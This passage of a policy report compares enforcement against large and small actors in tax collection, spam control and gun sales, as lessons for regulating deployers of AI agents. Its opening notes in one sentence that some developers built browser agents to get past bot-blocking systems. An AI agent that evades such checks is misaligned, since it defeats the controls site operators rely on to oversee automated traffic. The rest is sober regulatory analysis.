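To estimate that part, researchers could sample the payments, emails or web requests that services receive, then count how many came from agents and how many of those a known vendor could account for. This depends on recognising agents. At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests, and some developers had designed their browser agents to get past systems that block bots.

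## Tax: full records on large payers, little on small ones

Tax authorities have long had to enforce rules on people they know little about, and some publish estimates of how much tax they fail to collect. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, deals with about 2,000 large businesses and 5.1 million small ones, according to its *Tax by different customer groups* (2025). The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) reports that the large ones paid £337 billion in 2024–25, nearly two-fifths of everything HMRC raised. That figure includes tax they passed on for their employees and customers.

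The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe and the tax they pay. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) provisionally puts it at £59.2 billion for 2024–25, or 6.4 per cent of the tax owed. Small businesses account for 62 per cent of the gap, large businesses for 12 per cent and criminals for 8 per cent.

The tax system succeeds when judged by total revenue, even though it has poor information about small payers. A pound from a bank funds the same public services as a pound from a shop, so a government can tolerate a lot of unpaid tax among small businesses if it collects nearly everything from the rest.

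### Records that someone else keeps

Most employees cannot hide their wages from the tax authority. Through withholding, their employer deducts tax from each payment and sends it to the authority. Under third-party reporting, employers, banks and pension funds also tell the authority how much they paid each person, and the authority compares those figures with the person's tax return. An employee who leaves out a salary can expect the authority to ask about it. When a plumber's customers pay cash, the authority usually has to rely on the plumber to report the income.

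*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them, without warning them before they filed, and did not audit the rest. Auditors found that taxpayers had hidden only about 0.3 per cent of the income that a third party had reported, but roughly 40 per cent of the income that no third party had reported. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2 per cent.

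The following year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves. It told some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a one-in-two chance of an audit. People who received a letter declared more self-reported income than people who did not, and so did those who had been audited the year before. Neither the letters nor the audits changed how much third-party-reported income people declared, presumably because they already declared almost all of it. The kind of income a person had also predicted evasion much better than personal traits such as age or sex. Small operators may therefore comply less than large firms even if they are just as honest.

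The US Internal Revenue Service finds a similar pattern. Where payers report income and also withhold tax, as employers do with wages, taxpayers misreport 1 per cent of it. Where payers report the income but withhold nothing, the rate is 6 per cent. For income with little or no reporting, such as the earnings of people who run their own business, it is 55 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from reporting, and withholding adds a little more.

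These rates are the latest available but rest on old audits. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the projections for 2022 assume people complied as they did in 2014–2016. For the largest companies, the projections rely on audits of tax years 2005 to 2011. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but had not done so by mid-November 2026 (a delay covered in EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*). The estimates also leave out tax on illegal activities. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, estimated deliberate fraud separately in *Tax Fraud* (2026) but could narrow the annual loss only to between $116 billion and $304 billion.

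### British companies by size

The UK's corporation tax, a tax on company profits, allows a closer comparison because companies of every size pay it. HMRC generally counts a business as small if its turnover is below £10 million and large if it is above £200 million. The figures below are HMRC's estimates for 2024–25. The gap before checks is the tax that would have been lost if HMRC had not investigated anyone, and the final gap also includes bills that companies never paid.

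| Size of business | Tax due | Gap before HMRC's checks | Amount HMRC's checks recovered | Final gap, as a share of tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £38.7 billion | £17.1 billion | £0.2 billion | 44.6% |
| Mid-sized | £25.0 billion | £1.4 billion | £0.2 billion | 5.9% |
| Large | £52.0 billion | £4.9 billion | £2.7 billion | 4.3% |

If HMRC had checked nobody, large companies would have left about 9 per cent of their tax unpaid and small companies 44 per cent. HMRC recovered more than half of the large companies' missing tax and about 1 per cent of the small companies'. So large companies report more honestly to begin with, and HMRC is also much better at correcting them.

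The small companies' 44.6 per cent worsens the overall result less than one might expect, because they owe only a third of corporation tax and a smaller part of most other taxes. Payroll taxes are the clearest example, since almost nine-tenths of them reach HMRC through large and mid-sized employers, including charities and public bodies. A regulator of AI agents would be in a similar position if banks and national employers made nearly all the loan and hiring decisions that involve agents.

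HMRC scrutinises large businesses much more closely than small ones. According to the National Audit Office, it is investigating around half of all large business groups at any one time. It spends about £170,000 a year on compliance work for each large business and less than £150 for each small one. Each pound of this spending brings in about £58 from large businesses and £10 from small ones, by a broad measure that covers all taxes and includes losses HMRC prevented.

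Those returns are averages, though, and the next pound spent on businesses that HMRC already watches closely might earn much less. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's large business directorate doubles the amount of additional tax revenue secured* reports that HMRC had no data on what it would gain from investing more in large businesses rather than in other groups. The corporation tax figures suggest that little remains to collect from large companies. HMRC would gain £2.3 billion if every large company paid in full, and it would gain as much by reducing the small companies' tax gap by just over an eighth. The easiest gains from regulating large firms do run out, but it is unclear whether HMRC could reduce the small companies' gap at a reasonable cost.

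Much of the missing tax results from carelessness or error rather than fraud. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) attributes 35 per cent of the gap to carelessness, 16 per cent to error and 12 per cent to evasion. The shop that ranks CVs without sending notices is more like the careless taxpayers than the evaders.

Estimates for small businesses are also the least reliable. HMRC audits a random sample of them and scales up the results. Its estimate of their corporation tax gap rose from 24.3 per cent in 2018–19 to 42.4 per cent in 2021–22, and HMRC thinks some of that increase reflects better recording of what its auditors find. HMRC estimated the 2022–23 gap across all taxes at 4.8 per cent in 2024, then revised it to 5.7 per cent in 2025 and 6.6 per cent in 2026. If an agency with millions of tax returns can be wrong by this much, a regulator of AI agents should not infer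 from a lack of complaints that small deployers comply. It would learn more from randomly inspecting a few hundred employers than from a survey, because inspectors can ask to see the logs.

### Why large firms report truthfully

An employer and an employee could agree to declare a low wage, pay the rest in cash and share the tax they save. In *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (2016), Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, who also worked on the Danish experiment, explain why such deals fail in large firms.

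A firm with many employees and complicated work needs accurate records to function. The employees who run payroll, order supplies and prepare the accounts all rely on the same figures, so many of them would notice if the firm reported different ones to the tax authority. Kleven and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that any one of these employees could reveal the true records, deliberately or by accident. A family business can keep its misreporting secret because so few people know about it, and the business may have no accurate records to reveal.

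A firm's risk of being caught keeping false records rises quickly with the number of employees who know about them. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the records in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the secret survives the year with probability 0.99^*n*, which is about 95 per cent for five people and less than 1 per cent for 500. By the same arithmetic, a catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of small operators who could cause one grows.

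Kleven and colleagues use this argument to explain why governments in rich countries can collect so much tax. In a poor economy where most firms are small, weak enforcement keeps tax revenue low. As firms grow, their reports become reliable and governments can tax more.

The mechanism should work for deployer rules too. If a bank falsified its records of how an agent assesses loans, engineers, loan officers and compliance staff would know, whereas in the shop perhaps only the owner would. But the mechanism depends on how many people know, and agents may reduce that number. If the firm in the example replaced 480 of its 500 informed employees with agents, its chance of keeping the secret for a year would rise from under 1 per cent to about 82 per cent. Its revenue would be the same, and it would look just as large to a regulator. Reliable logs could make up for some of the lost witnesses,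 provided the firm cannot alter them.

### Firms that stay just below the line

In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) looked at how many firms reported each level of revenue. If firms ignored the unit, that number should change smoothly around €6 million, but too many firms were just below the line, which indicates that they were keeping their reported revenue down to avoid closer monitoring.

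The clustering was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that inspectors and records reinforce each other. An extra inspector achieves little if there is nothing to check, so firms with few records have less reason to avoid the unit. They estimate that Spain would gain substantially by extending the stricter monitoring to smaller businesses.

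Goldman and Miers predicted that internet companies near a size threshold would split up or outsource work. The Spanish firms suggest that companies could more easily adjust the number they report. California's rules on automated decisions have thresholds for revenue and for the number of people whose data a business handles, and the number of people is probably easier to understate. Colorado has no such threshold, but its attorney general would create an informal one by never pursuing businesses under a certain size.

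The Spanish result matters less for the largest AI developers, which are too few and too conspicuous to hide just below a threshold.

### Firms that change a different number

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' tax returns with information from third parties and notified firms whose declared revenue looked too low. Most did not respond. Those that responded raised their declared revenue, and they matched the third-party figure if the notice gave it.

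But companies pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs, and the authority had much less information about costs. Carrillo and colleagues report in their 2014 version that the firms declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit rose by only four cents. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the authority would collect one extra cent instead of the 25 it might have expected.

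Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to improve tax collection much in low-income countries. It could become more useful as it covers more transactions and authorities get better at checking the entries it doesn't cover. The high rate of non-response is a separate weakness, because detecting a breach achieves little when firms expect no consequences for ignoring a letter.

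Deployer rules also depend on claims that are hard to check. A Californian business might admit that its agent ranked 5,000 applicants, because the vendor's logs record it, but claim that a manager properly reviewed every ranking, which would take it outside the rules. A record of what the manager opened, and for how long, might disprove that claim, though more complete logs of the agent's work would not. Keeping such a record would mean closer surveillance of staff.

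### Platforms that report on their sellers

Online platforms seem well placed to report on small businesses because one platform handles sales for a great many of them. EU rules have required platforms to report their sellers' income to tax authorities since 2023, and the UK adopted similar rules in 2024. People who sell goods fewer than 30 times a year, for no more than €2,000 in total, are exempt.

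The United States has more experience with such reporting. Since 2011, companies that process card payments, along with many online marketplaces, have had to tell the IRS how much money their business customers receive. *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) found little overall change among people who run their own businesses. However, one group began to declare receipts equal to or slightly above the reported amount, and their declared receipts rose by up to 24 per cent. They also declared higher expenses, which no third party reports to the IRS, and this offset much of the increase in their taxable income. The study covers ordinary shops that take cards as well as online sellers, so it is only indirect evidence about platforms. Still, it shows the same evasive response as in Ecuador, in a rich country with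 a far stronger tax authority.

A platform can do more if it collects the tax itself. In *Inferring Tax Compliance from Pass-Through*, Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2021) studied local taxes on short stays booked through Airbnb. Hosts were supposed to pay these taxes themselves until Airbnb agreed with many local governments to add the tax to each booking and pass it on to them. If hosts had already been paying, the total price to guests should have changed little. By comparing prices and bookings before and after the agreements, the researchers inferred that hosts had paid the tax on at most 24 per cent of bookings. Once Airbnb collected the tax, hosts could avoid it only by taking bookings elsewhere. They could not reduce it by claiming higher costs, because the tax depends on the price of the stay and not on the host's profit.

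The difference between the two cases matters for AI rules. If a vendor only reports that the shop's agent ranked 200 applicants, the shop can still fail to send the notices or claim a human review that never happened. If the vendor's product sends the notices automatically, the shop would have to turn that function off or change products to avoid sending them.

Governments may not want all the information a platform can provide. In 2021 the US Congress lowered the reporting threshold for marketplaces and payment apps from $20,000 and 200 transactions a year to $600, with no minimum number of transactions. The IRS repeatedly postponed the change, and in 2025 Congress restored the old threshold before the new one took effect. Platforms therefore hold records on many small sellers that the IRS does not receive, because legislators chose not to require platforms to report them.

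### Which AI harms resemble unpaid tax

The total tax lost is the sum of what each taxpayer fails to pay, and many everyday harms from AI agents add up in the same way. For these harms, the tax record supports the view that rules can achieve a lot even if small operators often ignore them, provided that large firms account for most of the decisions.

Extra tax from one payer can make up for tax another doesn't pay, but a bank's fair treatment of its applicants doesn't help someone whom a shop's AI agent unfairly rejects. A rule could prevent most unfair decisions and still leave people who apply mainly to small employers with very little protection. A government that cares about the worst-protected applicants should look at compliance by size of employer as well as in total, as HMRC does for tax.

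A tax authority can also demand unpaid tax years later, with interest. Similarly, a lender can refund customers whom a faulty agent overcharged, if it can identify them from its logs. Wrongful refusals are harder to put right. A bank can reconsider a loan, but by the time a job applicant learns why an agent ranked them last, the employer has hired someone else and the applicant can expect compensation at most.

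Even when the loss is money, recovery usually falls well short. The IRS (2024) projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 and expected to collect only $90 billion of it, about 13 per cent, through late payments and enforcement. In Britain, HMRC recovered most of the missing corporation tax from large companies and hardly any from small ones. The chance to correct mistakes later is therefore another reason to expect rules on large firms to work well, but it gives little reason to expect the same for small operators. Losses from false invoices can be added up, but the victims may never find the person who took the money.

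Tax authorities also depend on large payers to report on small ones. This meets Kraakman's condition of detection at reasonable cost, because employers have to know what they pay their staff anyway. Employers also have a reason to record wages in full, since wages reduce their taxable profit. An AI vendor knows how often a customer's agent runs, but it may not know which runs decide job applications, and it has no comparable reason to report on a paying customer.

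Third-party reporting would work best for AI rules where an outside company already records the regulated event. A job site, for example, records how many people applied for a post, and could give that number to a regulator to compare with the number of notices the employer sent. This would work whether the employer's agent ran on a commercial product or an open-weight model, because the job site's records do not depend on the agent. But if a shop advertises a job in its window and ranks the CVs on its own computer, no outsider has a record to compare, and the regulator knows about as little as a tax authority knows about a plumber who takes cash.

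The experience with tax is no reassurance about harms that a single event can cause. A government can lose 6.4 per cent of its revenue every year and still pay its bills, but it could not tolerate the same failure rate in preventing engineered epidemics.

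## Spam: rules on senders, and pressure on the firms senders need

Spam resembles the problem of hidden AI operators more closely than unpaid tax does, because investigators often don't know who sent an unwanted email, while tax authorities know who most taxpayers are, even when they know little about what those people earn. Swire counted spammers among the "mice". Companies and researchers have also spent two decades putting pressure on the hosts, banks and mailbox providers that spammers need, so we can compare that approach with rules on senders.

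### What CAN-SPAM requires, and who complied

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 took effect on 1 January 2004. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, explains that the Act lets a company email people who never asked to hear from it. But the company must give accurate information about the sender, write a subject line that fits the message, label the message as an advertisement and include a physical address. It must also offer a working way to opt out and act on opt-out requests within ten business days. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

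Large retailers mostly complied. In 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main agency enforcing the Act, tested 100 top online merchants. All of them told recipients that they could opt out and gave them a way to do it, and 89 per cent honoured the request, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). Before the Act, 66 per cent of opt-out links in commercial email did not work, an FTC official told the trade publication Chief Marketer. That figure covers commercial email in general, while the 2005 test covered only leading retailers, so comparing the two probably exaggerates the improvement.

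Spammers mostly ignored the Act. The email-filtering company MX Logic checked a random 10,000 spam messages every week in 2004 and found that 97 per cent broke the law, as Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports. Compliance fell as low as 0.54 per cent in July and recovered to 7 per cent in December, which was about the highest it reached. In the Act's third year compliance never reached 1 per cent, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

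Both sets of figures can be right because the samples were chosen differently. The FTC checked how well-known companies behaved. MX Logic examined messages already recognisable as spam, and a retailer that honours opt-outs is unlikely to send many of those. A regulator of AI agents would find the same contrast if it audited national banks' loan decisions and then examined false invoices.

The Act therefore did some good without affecting the worst senders. For example, someone who bought shoes online could stop the shop's weekly emails.

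### The case against a do-not-email registry

Congress also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry. The model was the do-not-call list, on which Americans had registered more than 61.5 million telephone numbers by the end of May 2004. In a February 2004 poll, 92 per cent of those who had signed up said they were getting fewer sales calls.

The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against copying the do-not-call list for email. The agency argued that the list worked because most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses that cared about their reputations, and because telephone companies recorded the number behind each call for billing. Anyone tempted to break the rules knew that investigators could find them. Most bulk emailers cared little about their reputations, and the email system let them falsify everything except the recipient's address. Many also sent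 their messages through other people's infected computers.

The FTC obtained figures from internet providers that show how expensive it was to get past these disguises. In 2003 one large provider collected over 45 million spam messages in accounts it had set up as bait. It could link only about 2.6 million of them, or 6 per cent, to anyone responsible. Those messages came from 271 parties, and the provider gathered enough evidence to sue or warn 91 of them. Its legal teams spent about 12,100 hours on this before any litigation began, an average of 133 hours for each of the 91. A lawsuit could then cost from under $100,000 to more than $2 million.

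A registry might also have increased spam. Honest marketers would have needed a way to check which addresses to remove from their mailing lists, and spammers could have used the same check to find out which addresses were real. Scrambling the registry would not have solved this, because anyone who already had an address could still test whether it was listed. Most duties on AI deployers don't carry this risk; a bank's logs, for example, are of little use to a fraudster.

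Advertisers reached the same conclusion. The Association of National Advertisers told the FTC that spammers were sophisticated criminals who would never comply, according to MediaPost's *ANA to FTC* (2004). The prediction was fair, but advertisers had their own reasons to make it, since they would have had to comply. The FTC's case is more convincing because the agency also hired three independent computer scientists to assess the security problems.

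The FTC recommended fixing the email system first, through authentication, which lets the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names, such as a bank's. The agency hoped the industry would agree on a standard, and said it might consider requiring one if the industry did not.

### Whether the Act reduced spam

In its 2005 review, the FTC judged the Act effective. Legitimate marketers were following it, and the authorities and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases. The FTC also cited signs that spam was declining. MX Logic classed 67 per cent of email as spam in the first eight months of 2005, nine per cent less than a year earlier, and AOL said its members had received 75 per cent less spam in 2004 than in 2003. In a press release, the FTC said rigorous enforcement had deterred spammers.

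But filters were improving at the same time. Some providers told the FTC that they now rejected more than 80 per cent of incoming email at the point of connection. When FTC staff posted addresses on the internet to attract spam, the filters of two free email services blocked 86 and 95 per cent of what arrived. Deterring spammers and improving filters both reduce the spam that reaches an inbox, so AOL's figure cannot be used to separate their effects. The FTC acknowledged that filtering might have done more than the law, according to Mark (2005).

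Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, studied about 2.07 million messages that bait addresses received between February 1998 and December 2008. Using an interrupted time series, Kigerl modelled the underlying pattern in monthly counts and tested whether it changed when the Act took effect. There was no detectable change in the volume of spam, the share of messages that mentioned a way to opt out, or the share that seemed to come from the United States.

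This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The central estimate was a fall in volume of about 12 per cent, but the data would also fit anything from a fall of 55 per cent to a rise of nearly 70 per cent. The method could also miss an effect that came and went with prosecutions.

Kigerl's later study looked for such an effect. It used about 5.5 million messages, up to November 2013, and compared the amount of spam each month with news reports of enforcement. More trials and convictions in one month predicted less spam in the next. Fines made no apparent difference, which Kigerl attributes to the large incomes of many spammers. Spam rose with the number of detentions reported in the news, but fell with the total number of days spammers spent in detention. Kigerl suggests that a very short stay makes the punishment look trivial and so emboldens others.

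That may be right, but the result could also be due to chance. The full paper, *Deterring Spammers*, tested 13 measures of enforcement. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The results for trials, convictions and long detention at least point the same way, but the emboldening effect needs confirmation from other data.

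Enforcement may also have moved some spam abroad. *Email spam origins* (2016) used the same set of messages and found that more trials and media attention predicted less spam linked to the United States. The effect was largest for the registration of web domains. Some American spammers may have given up, but others could have registered their domains in another country. A regulator that counted only domestic spam would have recorded a success in either case.

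On this evidence, the duties on senders changed how lawful companies behaved. If the Act affected criminals at all, it did so through prosecution, and the FTC's figures show that finding each defendant took a lot of work.

### Disconnecting a host

On 11 November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. This did more to reduce spam in a day than the Act had visibly done in five years. Criminals used McColo's servers to control botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge. Researchers believed that botnets controlled from McColo sent more than 75 per cent of the world's spam. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports that the carriers acted after a journalist, Brian Krebs, brought them evidence he had spent months collecting.

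The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from companies that counted only the spam left after their blocklists had rejected messages from known bad sources.

That explanation also means many people noticed less of a change than the totals suggest. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge researcher, examined a British internet provider's incoming email to see whether the disconnection had removed only easily blocked spam (*How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Light Blue Touchpaper, 2009). Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reported that the drop was uneven across recipients and that some filtering methods became less effective afterwards.

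The spammers recovered fairly quickly. McColo regained a connection through another carrier for a few hours, and the infected computers started sending again. By 8 December Mega-D, one of the main botnets, was again sending large volumes of spam, according to Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* (2008). Google found that spam had risen by 156 per cent between November and late January (Boulton 2009). Since spam had initially fallen by 70 per cent, that rise would put it at about 77 per cent of its old level. By the second half of March it had fully recovered, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

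If the recovery was steady, the disconnection prevented roughly as much spam as spammers had previously sent in six weeks. That is a large effect for one journalist's work. But the computers were still infected, and their controllers only had to find another host. An operator with a downloaded AI model could do the same.

### Following the money

A spammer who sells something also needs a way to take payment. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the whole route from the email to the bank in *Click Trajectories* (2011). According to *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, the team analysed 969 million spam emails and identified the websites that sold medicines, replica goods and software. It matched these sites to affiliate programmes, which pay spammers a commission on sales, then bought goods from each programme and recorded which bank took the money.

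Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam that advertised these products. The Azerbaijani bank processed more than 60 per cent of the team's purchases, according to the project's page at the research centre ICIR. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) adds that spammers rarely changed banks because changing was expensive. Nearly all the purchases that went through were delivered, so the sellers were running real shops and could lose customers.

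The researchers proposed that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers, much as restrictions already blocked some online gambling payments (Discover's *How to stop spammers* also notes the civil liberties concerns). Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The 95 per cent also covers only spam that sells goods, not messages that carry viruses, which involve no payment.

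Brand owners and card networks soon made similar efforts to cut sellers off from their banks. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked the banking relationships of counterfeit medicine and software sellers over two years. They combined their own test purchases with information about these efforts, and examined how the sellers resisted. They treat payment as a continuing contest in which a seller who loses one account looks for another.

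Such a contest favours whichever side can repeat its move more cheaply. Suppose, for illustration, that a seller takes $5,000 a day and needs two weeks to arrange a new bank. Each closure then costs the seller $70,000 in lost sales, while the investigator only has to pay for another test purchase and write another complaint. If the seller could open a new account overnight, the same complaint would cost only $5,000. The time it takes to replace a service therefore matters more than how few firms provide it. By some estimates McColo was an even tighter bottleneck than the three banks, but spammers still found a way round it in months.

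Test purchases also avoid the problem the FTC could not solve, because they reveal the seller's bank even if nobody learns the seller's name. The intermediary can then act against an account, which is much easier than acting against an anonymous person.

### The mailbox providers' own rules

Twenty years after the FTC recommended authentication, the largest mailbox providers began requiring bulk senders to use it. Google's rules, announced in 2023 and introduced in February 2024, apply to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day (Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo introduced similar rules but set no fixed threshold. According to the email company Mailgun, a Yahoo manager said any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

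Google can enforce its rules without suing or even identifying anyone who breaks them. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google limits how fast it accepts messages that fail a check, and returns an error code specifying the problem. A lawful business that wants to reach its customers has to fix its settings.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50 per cent more bulk senders had started to follow best practice. These figures come from *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by Valimail, which sells authentication services and so has reason to publicise them. An earlier Google rule requiring some form of authentication from every sender had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

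However, an unauthenticated message is not necessarily spam. Many of the missing 265 billion were probably ordinary newsletters from companies that have since corrected their settings. Even if all of them were spam, they would equal only about 5 per cent of what Gmail blocks in a year, based on Google's figure of nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Spammers can also authenticate their own domains. Like an agent identifier, authentication shows where a message came from, not whether the sender is honest. But it makes impersonating a bank harder and lets filters screen mail by the domain's past behaviour. In its 2005 review, the FTC expected authentication to work this way, together with systems that track senders' reputations.

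Any numerical limit gives people a reason to stay below it, as Spanish firms did with the tax authority's revenue threshold. A spammer could stay below Google's limit by spreading messages over many domains. But this would weaken Google's rules less than it would weaken a law that exempts small senders, because their messages still have to pass Google's ordinary filters.

The rules also affect honest senders unevenly. In Mailgun's survey, 63 per cent of senders were at least somewhat familiar with the new requirements, and high-volume senders knew them better. A small company that has never heard of authentication may learn that it is required only when its emails stop reaching customers.

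### What the law did and what filters did

Spam made up 44.99 per cent of global email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Kigerl (2009) cites a figure of 45 per cent for 2003, the year Congress passed CAN-SPAM, and a Microsoft estimate of 97 per cent for 2009. Companies count spam differently, and its share also depends on how much legitimate email people send, so we can't conclude much from the match between 2003 and 2025. But two decades of law have plainly not eliminated spam.

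Most people see little of this spam. Google says Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. If 4,500 of every 10,000 emails are spam and a filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, only four or five get through. Filters are therefore the main reason email is still usable, and authentication rules helped them. The Act's clearest achievement was to make opt-outs work at companies willing to obey it.

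Unlike any rule on senders, filters work equally well against a shop, a criminal and someone in a country with no spam law, because they protect the recipient without requiring anything of the sender. They need large firms to run them. The nine providers that the FTC questioned for its 2005 review held over 60 per cent of the market for consumer email accounts, so a few companies' decisions could protect most users.

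This protection costs money and also blocks some legitimate email. Businesses spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004, up from $300 million the year before. By one measure in the FTC's review, American providers' filters blocked an average of 3.3 per cent of the legitimate marketing email tested in early 2005, and 1.4 per cent in the next quarter.

Less spam does not always mean less harm, either. While the FTC was reporting that volumes had levelled off, spammers were turning from advertisements to viruses and phishing, in which a message imitates a trusted company to obtain passwords or bank details. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005. CAN-SPAM does not cover phishing, because the messages are not commercial advertisements, so prosecutors had to rely on older fraud laws. Someone who judged the Act by the number of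 messages would have missed this change, just as someone who counts tokens misses what AI agents do.

### Volume and payment

Filters and payment controls work well against spam because each message earns so little. Kigerl cites one operation that made only one sale per 12.5 million messages. If each sale brought in $100, a million messages would earn $8. Such a business survives only if sending is almost free. If a filter lets through 0.1 per cent of messages instead of 1 per cent, the spammer has to send ten times as many to make the same sales. A cost that would hardly matter to a shop emailing its regular customers can therefore put a spammer out of business.

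An attacker who needs to succeed only once has no such weakness. Suppose a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attempts to break into hospitals, and an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, and with 5,000 attempts it is over 99 per cent. A spammer with the same success rate would be close to ruin, but the attacker may want only one intrusion. If the aim is destruction, the attacker also sells nothing, so there is no bank to cut off. A supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA can still help, but it has to stop the first dangerous order, whereas a card network can learn from a spammer's first thousand sales.

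The false invoices fall between these two cases. One paid invoice can be worth thousands of dollars, so the fraudster doesn't need to send millions and could easily stay below a limit of 5,000 messages a day. Filters that look for bulk email may not catch the invoices either. In 2004 the FTC described spammers who customised each message so that a mass mailing looked like individual letters, and an AI agent can write a new invoice for every victim. But the fraudster still has to receive the money, and a bank can freeze the account when victims complain.

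## Firearms: rules on licensed dealers, and guns obtained elsewhere

American gun law puts most of its duties on licensed dealers, and a buyer whom a dealer would refuse can look elsewhere. That buyer needs to find a seller only once, whereas a spammer needs a bank for every sale. Researchers have measured the effects of such rules on dealers for about three decades. Their findings are most relevant to the idea of making large firms police small operators, because a gun dealer, like a model provider or a cloud host, has to screen customers who may later do harm.

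### Licensed dealers and private sellers

Anyone in the business of selling guns in the United States needs a federal licence and must record each sale. Federal law bars some people, such as those with felony convictions, from owning guns. For a long time, dealers in many states could not tell whether a customer was lying about being allowed to own one. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which licenses and inspects dealers, called this an "honor system" (ATF (2000), *Commerce in Firearms in the United States*). The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act replaced it with background checks, which began in February 1994 for handguns and November 1998 for all guns that dealers sell.

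The dealer sends the buyer's application to a national system run by the FBI, which usually answers within minutes. If the dealer has no answer after three business days, the sale can go ahead, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains. In its first year the system processed more than 10 million checks. The FBI handled about half of them and blocked 89,836 sales, just under 2 per cent of the checks it handled.

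Federal law does not require a private person who sells a gun to a neighbour to run a background check. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026), in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, cite survey estimates that 28 to 43 per cent of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer. By the same paper's count, twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have extended checks to most private handgun sales.

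Some of those buyers still go through a check. *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 2017) reports a 2015 survey of 1,613 gun owners. Among those who had acquired their latest gun in the previous two years, 22 per cent did so without a check. For private purchases, the figure was 50 per cent overall, 26 per cent in states that regulate private sales and 57 per cent in states that do not. The sample was small, so the true difference between states could be much narrower. Respondents may also have misremembered a check, or said they had one because it sounds better.

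### Where prisoners got their guns

By that survey, checks covered 78 per cent of recent acquisitions. They covered far fewer of the guns that people carried while committing crimes. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, used face-to-face interviews with 24,848 state and federal prisoners in 2016. About a fifth of prisoners had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. They reported these sources:

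| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43% |
| Family, friend or other individual | 25% |
| Shop, pawnbroker, flea market or gun show | 10% |
| Theft | 6% |
| Other, including guns found at the scene | 17% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some prisoners named several sources. Only 0.8 per cent got a gun at a gun show, although gun shows are prominent in the political debate over private sales. Just under 7 per cent bought from a licensed dealer and said the dealer ran a check.

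The gun industry and its critics interpret these numbers differently. Keane (2019), in *Inmate Survey*, published by the industry's trade association, takes them as proof that criminals rarely buy from retailers, and notes that the retail share among state prisoners has dropped by 10 percentage points since the survey began. On this reading, more rules for shops would mostly burden people who were never going to commit a crime. But criminals may avoid shops because shops run checks and keep records. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it records where prisoners got their guns, not where they would have gone without the law.

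The survey has other limits too. Three in ten of the prisoners selected did not take part, and more than a tenth of those who had carried a gun gave no usable answer about its source. Some may not have wanted to name a relative who supplied it, and a relative may have recently got the gun from a shop. About 11 per cent of those who had carried a gun said that someone had given it to them or bought it for them.

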